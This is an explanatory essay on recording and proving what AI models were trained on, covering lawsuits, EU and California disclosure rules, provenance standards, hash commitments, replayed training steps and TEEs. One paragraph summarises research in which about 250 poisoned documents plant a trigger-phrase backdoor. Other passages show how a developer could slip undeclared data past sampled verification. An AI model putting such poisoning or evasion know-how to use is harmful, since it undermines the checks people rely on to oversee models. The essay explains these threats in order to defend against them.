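Records of training data can also help people who sue the developer. Thubron notes in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* that court documents indicated Anthropic had a library of more than seven million pirated books. A developer that doubts whether its past downloads were legal has a reason not to keep a clear list of them, though courts can punish a company that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit.

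Privacy regulators can order a company to delete a model and the data behind it. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, had misled customers about face recognition and kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. A 2021 order required Everalbum to delete those photographs and the face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. A company in that position with 12 models would lose only three if it could show that the other nine had not used the pictures, but without records it might lose all 12.

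Security engineers want records of where training data came from because attackers can poison it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in any of them. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, and fewer than two in every million were poisoned. The main backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and subtler sabotage may take more documents. Still, an attacker apparently doesn't need to control a fixed share of the data, a requirement that would have made large models harder to poison. Records of origin can't identify the malicious documents, but once someone finds one, engineers can use the records to trace its source and remove everything else that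 came from there.

Developers also want to know how much of their training data came from other models. In model collapse, each model trains on the previous model's output and loses some of the variety in human writing. If a word makes up one in a million words of human text, a million words of generated text have about a 37% chance of not containing it. When the word is missing, a model trained only on that text can't learn it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated model collapse in *Nature* in 2024, in an experiment where the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits.

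It is less clear how much model collapse matters in practice. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that collapse does not occur if developers keep the human text and add generated text to it. In 2025 Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models and found that training on web pages rephrased by a model did no visible harm, while training on textbooks written from scratch by a model led to some signs of collapse. A useful record would therefore identify the kind of AI text in a file. Developers could use watermarks to filter out some AI text, but only where the watermarks have survived. The date of a text is by itself a fairly good guide to whether a person wrote it, since people wrote nearly all the text that was online before late 2022.

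### What developers must publish

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires this summary to describe the model, the sources of its data, and how the developer dealt with copyright and illegal content. The Commission says it tried to balance the public's interest against trade secrets, so the amount of detail required varies by type of source.

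| What someone might ask | What the EU template requires |
|---|---|
| Which websites did the developer crawl? | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content, or the top 5% or 1,000 names for small companies |
| Which large public datasets did it use? | Their names |
| Which works did it license? | Limited information |
| Which other private datasets did it get? | Names only if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
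| Which AI models wrote synthetic data for it? | Names of models on the market, and a description of any others |
| In what proportions? | No exact mix, only total size in three very broad ranges |
| Did it use my book? | No answer |

The Commission recommends that developers answer questions about unlisted websites, but doesn't require it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to comply with mandatory requirements, but it won't check whether a developer used a particular work.

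California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind a generative AI system, including their sources or owners and whether they contain copyrighted works or personal information. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were broad and left out details of specific datasets. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, data from users and trainers, synthetic data, and "trillions of tokens", a description that almost any large developer could give. But xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it would have to give away trade secrets.

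The EU's rule has at least made developers publish summaries of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January and found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that the brief descriptions of training data that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published with their new models were far less detailed than the template requires. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the rule. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent formal requests on 29 August to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor joined its informal talks. By early December *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker run by the AI Accountability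 Lab in Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, listed 80 summaries, including some from all six companies. It also listed 46 models that the lab thought needed a summary but didn't have one.

### What a novelist can find out

Suppose a novelist wants to know whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on her book. OpenAI discloses that the training data includes text from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, but not which of the archive's regular snapshots it used, so she can't check whether they contained her text. OpenAI made the same disclosure for the earlier GPT-5.5. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) lists types of site, such as technical documentation and maths sites, and top-level domains such as .com, .org and .net, a description that rules out very little of the web.

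The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Even a list that met the template's requirements would omit most small sites. A developer that had crawled a million domains would name the 100,000 with the most content, and a novelist's own website would be unlikely to be among them. If a pirated copy of her book was on a large file-sharing site, the list would name the site but not the book.

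The template is more useful for limiting future crawling. It calls for developers to name their crawlers, and a site owner who knows a crawler's name can instruct it not to crawl the site. Some companies, including Mistral, had omitted the names when the lab checked in August.

Of the 64 summaries the lab had graded by December, six got an A or A+ for transparency, none of them from a company with a leading model. Every OpenAI summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's did no better. Blankvoort and colleagues count optional fields as if they were compulsory, so a D+ doesn't mean that a company broke the law. But the writers who sued Anthropic got their evidence about pirate libraries through the lawsuit, and a novelist today would probably have to sue to get the same kind of evidence.

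### A standard record

Before 2025, developers had little guidance on what a record should contain. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in a position paper that data authenticity, consent and provenance for AI were "all broken", because each existing tool dealt with only part of the problem. In a related audit of more than 1,800 text datasets, Longpre's team found that more than 70% had no stated license on popular hosting sites, and that more than half of the licenses listed there were wrong.

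Since then, Europe and California have made some disclosure compulsory, and companies have started to agree on a format. The Data & Trust Alliance's *Leading Corporations Introduce Data Provenance Standards* (2023) proposed eight standards for describing a dataset, which IBM and 18 other companies helped write. In March 2025 the work moved to OASIS, a standards body, with the backing of Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat (OASIS, 2025). The record below, for an invented collection of lift repair reports, covers the areas listed in Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*.

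| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title and identifier | Lift repair reports 2019–2024, LR-0047 |
| Source | Northfield Lifts, service database |
| Lineage | Combined from LR-0012 and LR-0031, duplicates removed in March 2025 |
| Legal rights | Copyright Northfield Lifts, licensed for model training until 2030 |
| Privacy and protection | Confidential, customers' names removed with a named program |
| Recency | Written between January 2019 and December 2024 |
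| Data type | Text by technicians, about 3% drafted with an AI assistant |
| Intended use | Training a model that suggests repairs |
| Restrictions | No resale, storage in the EU only |

The lineage entry is the most important one for provenance. CMSWire describes it as a set of pointers to the records of the datasets that went into the current one, so a reader can trace the data back to LR-0012 and whatever came before it. The privacy entry names a software tool because IBM asked for that when it tested the standards. Anyone can record which tool they ran without making the legal judgement needed to call data "anonymous".

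IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) found that provenance records helped its staff approve datasets faster. IBM gave no figures, it helped write the standards, and it changed other parts of the process at the same time. The benefit is still plausible, since staff otherwise have to track down missing details by hand.

The format is still new. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a draft to public comment until 12 June. Kelly (2026), in *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0*, recorded six votes in favour of publishing it, one more than it needed, which is few for a format meant to serve every industry. The format suits a bank buying a dataset from a supplier that knows where the data came from, but it doesn't stop Northfield Lifts from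 writing 3% when the true figure is 30%.

### Committing to the data

A developer can make its records harder to rewrite by publishing a hash of its training data before training starts. A program hashes each file, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, called the root, remains. Changing any file would change the root. To show later that a certain file was in a collection of a billion, the developer supplies the file and about 30 hashes, one for each round of pairing, and anyone can use them to recompute the root and compare it with the published one.

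The *DTA Provenance Standards Demo*, an unofficial example for the alliance's standards, does something similar with Git, the program software engineers use to track changes. The demo advises most projects against using a blockchain, since a company that only needs to keep its own records accurate gains nothing from one.

Like any list of hashes, though, a root doesn't prove that the developer trained on that collection and nothing else.

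### Rechecking the training

Training consists of many small steps. In each one, a program feeds the model a batch of text and adjusts the weights. The same starting weights, batch and program should give the same result, so someone who has all three can repeat a step and compare the results. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) used this idea with a signed tree of hashes, but a complete check required repeating the whole training run. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud named the goal "proof of training data" and looked for methods that need less computation.

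One of their methods uses the fact that a model briefly does better on text it has just seen. If a copy saved partway through training doesn't do better on the batch that the developer says came just before, something is wrong with the developer's account. Liu and Sharma (2026) object in *Training Witnesses* that this check can confirm the declared data while missing a small amount of undeclared data, which is what someone trying to poison the model would add. They propose their own method.

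1. A recording program on the developer's machine hashes each batch of text before the model trains on it.

2. The recorder takes a fingerprint of the weights before and after the step. It multiplies them by a fixed random matrix, which gives a much smaller set of numbers, and hashes the result. This is far quicker than saving a full copy of the model.

3. It adds the hashes to a signed chain in which every entry depends on the one before. The fingerprint at the end of one step has to match the fingerprint at the start of the next, so the developer can't quietly change the weights in between.

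4. At random, it repeats some of the steps and checks that they give the recorded result.

5. An outside verifier later checks the chain and confirms that the final model matches its last fingerprint.

With a model of two billion parameters, this made training take up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory. If cost rose in proportion to time, the proof would add up to $19 million to a $100 million training run. Nobody has shown that the overhead stays this low for a model hundreds of times larger.

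The random checks catch large cheats much better than small ones. Suppose the recorder repeats 1% of the steps. A developer that used undeclared data in 300 steps would escape detection with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If it used such data in only ten steps, it would escape about 90% of the time, and the recorder would have to repeat about 26% of all steps to bring that down to 5%. A batch for a large model contains millions of tokens, so 250 poisoned documents would fit easily into ten steps. The checks therefore give good protection to a rights holder worried about a whole pirate library, but much less to a security engineer worried about an insider.

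The larger weakness is that the recorder runs on a machine the developer controls. Liu and Sharma hide the recorder's secrets in deliberately scrambled code and assume that the developer can't forge or extract them. In 2004, cryptographers broke an influential early design for hiding keys this way. *OVIG* (2026) avoids the problem by having the developer publish hashes of its saved states. A committee then picks some intervals and repeats the training in them. The committee needs the training data to do this, so the method suits public data better than a company's secret data.

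A developer could also train a model in secret and present the result as its untrained starting point. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes this method of cheating. To address it, Choi and colleagues require the developer to commit to a random seed, from which anyone can recreate genuine starting weights.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle show what a model was trained on without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer proves that committed data produced committed weights, and auditors can then query both. But generating the proofs is slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with a trillion parameters would take about a day per step.

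### Attested training and signed models

A TEE is a more practical way to keep the data private. The developer runs the training program inside it, and the hardware signs a report containing the hash of the program, the root of the dataset and the hash of the finished weights. An outsider who trusts the chip maker and has reviewed the program can conclude that the weights came from that dataset. Encryption slows training by 11 to 13% in the better tests, similar to the overhead of Liu and Sharma's method, but the TEE covers every training step rather than a sample. Liu and Sharma's recorder could also run inside a TEE, where it would be safer than in scrambled code.

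But the developer often owns or controls the machines it trains on. In attested training, this makes the operator the party whose honesty is in doubt, rather than just a possible attacker, as it is when a hospital uses private inference. The operator also has months alone with the hardware. The cheap interposers that researchers have used against server memory are therefore a greater worry than in private inference. Training in another company's data center would help, provided that company doesn't want the same result as the developer.

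Signing is the easiest of these measures. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025, and a publisher can sign a dataset in the same way. But a signature doesn't prove what a model was trained on, because a developer could just as validly sign a model trained on stolen books.

| Measure | What an outsider can check | What remains uncertain |
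|---|---|---|
| Record in a standard format | What the supplier stated | Whether it is true |
| Published root of the dataset | Whether a given file was in the collection | Whether the developer trained on it, or on other data too |
| Replay of sampled steps | Whether those steps followed from the declared data | The steps nobody repeated, and the recorder's honesty |
| Training inside a TEE | Which program and data produced the weights | Whether the developer broke the hardware |
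| Signed model | Who published it, and that it is unchanged | Everything about its training |

### Why "we didn't use it" is harder

A developer can prove that it trained a model on a book by producing one file and showing one training step that included it. Proving that it didn't use the book requires accounting for every step, because the book could have been used in any step missing from the record.

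If the developer can do that, and it sorted the file hashes before building the tree, it can show that a book's file is absent by revealing two neighbouring hashes with nothing between them where the book's hash would be. This excludes only that exact file, because a pirated scan or a copy with one comma changed has a different hash. Liu and Sharma use a second kind of hash that can find an exact passage inside a larger file. It can detect scans and long quotations if the text is identical, but not translations or close paraphrases. To find those, someone has to search the text itself, perhaps with a program in a TEE that reads everything and releases only the answer.

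Even a perfect search covers only the model's own training data. If another model was trained on the novel and then generated a million training examples for the new model, the novel could have influenced the new model without a sentence of it appearing in the new model's data. To answer "no" honestly, the developer would also need training records for that other model, and for any model that generated training data for it.

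Liu and Sharma's method also requires the verifier to have at least the finished weights, but most of the models that rights holders sue over have secret weights.

### What the records can't recover

Nobody recorded the origin of most web text. A crawler records the address and date of a page but not who wrote it, whether they copied it, or whether they would object to its use. Finding out who holds the rights is harder than hashing the data. A single processor core that hashes a gigabyte a second would process a training set of 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes, in about 17 hours. Checking 10 million websites for rights holders at five minutes each would take a team of 400 people about a year, and many of their answers would be guesses.

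Synthetic data makes the origin of training material even harder to trace. Adobe promoted its image generator Firefly as safe for business because it had trained on licensed and public-domain pictures. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the training images were AI-generated, some of them by Midjourney, a company that artists were suing over its own training data. Adobe had permission to use these images because contributors had uploaded them to its stock library, but that permission didn't establish where Midjourney had got its training data. The EU's template covers the name of a model used to generate training data, but not the sources of that model's own training data.

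Developers probably can't prove what older models were trained on. A developer that publishes a root today for a model it trained in 2023 could leave out any data it liked, and repeating the whole run to check would cost as much as the original. The EU gives developers until August 2027 to publish a summary of the training data for models that were on sale before August 2025, but the summary can only be as good as the files the developer kept. New models built from older ones have the same problem, because a company that modifies an existing model has to describe only the data it added.

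Developers treat the choice and mixture of data as one of their main advantages, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* notes that they may not want to show anyone their training transcripts, which include the weights. Cryptographic proofs and trusted execution environments (TEEs) would let them prove facts about the data while keeping it private, so secrecy is a weaker reason to refuse proof than to refuse the disclosure that laws now require. A developer that cites secrecy to justify vague summaries of its training data could offer attested answers to specific questions, but no leading developer appears to do so.

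### Testing the finished model

Some researchers hope to test the model itself instead of relying on training records. A membership test checks whether a model assigns a text a higher probability than it would if it had not been trained on that text. This works badly for large models, which are trained on most of their data only once. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues tried several such tests on models whose training data is public, and in most settings the tests did barely better than guessing.

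A model's ability to reproduce a book is much better evidence that it was trained on that book. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel. But it had not memorised most of the other books they tested, including ones it had very likely been trained on, so a model's failure to reproduce a book doesn't show that the book was absent from its training data.

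Authors can also plant evidence in advance. A novelist could write 1,000 meaningless sentences, pick one at random and hide it on her website. If a later model wasn't trained on her page, the chance that it assigns that sentence a higher probability than the other 999 is one in 1,000. Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that choosing at random gives the test a known rate of false alarms, which ordinary membership tests lack. The method doesn't help with books already in circulation. Developers may also filter out odd or repeated sentences, and the novelist needs to see the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access often don't show.

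Testing a model can sometimes catch a developer that used a work and denies it, but it can't prove that an honest developer didn't use the work. Tests are also little use for detecting poisoned training data, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger phrase has almost no chance of guessing it.

### Licensing instead of proof

Licensing is a more plausible substitute for full records, at least for copyright. If a developer pays for everything it uses, a rights holder has less reason to ask what happened to each work. Bria AI trains its image generator only on licensed data, so its summary had relatively little to disclose, as Blankvoort and colleagues point out. The Anthropic settlement paid about $3,000 for each eligible book on a list of downloads, and nobody had to work out what a particular book had contributed to Claude.

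Even that settlement needed the list, and a common fund that developers paid licence fees into would also need some record of use to divide the money, unless every author got the same amount. A photographer who hears that a company uses only licensed pictures has to take its word for it, and a company that had trained on pirated pictures would say the same.

A licence also doesn't help with the other reasons for keeping records. The poisoned document may come from a supplier with a valid contract, and Everalbum's problem involved photographs that people had willingly uploaded themselves. A company that licenses all its data still has to know which models it trained on a photograph when a customer asks for that photograph back.
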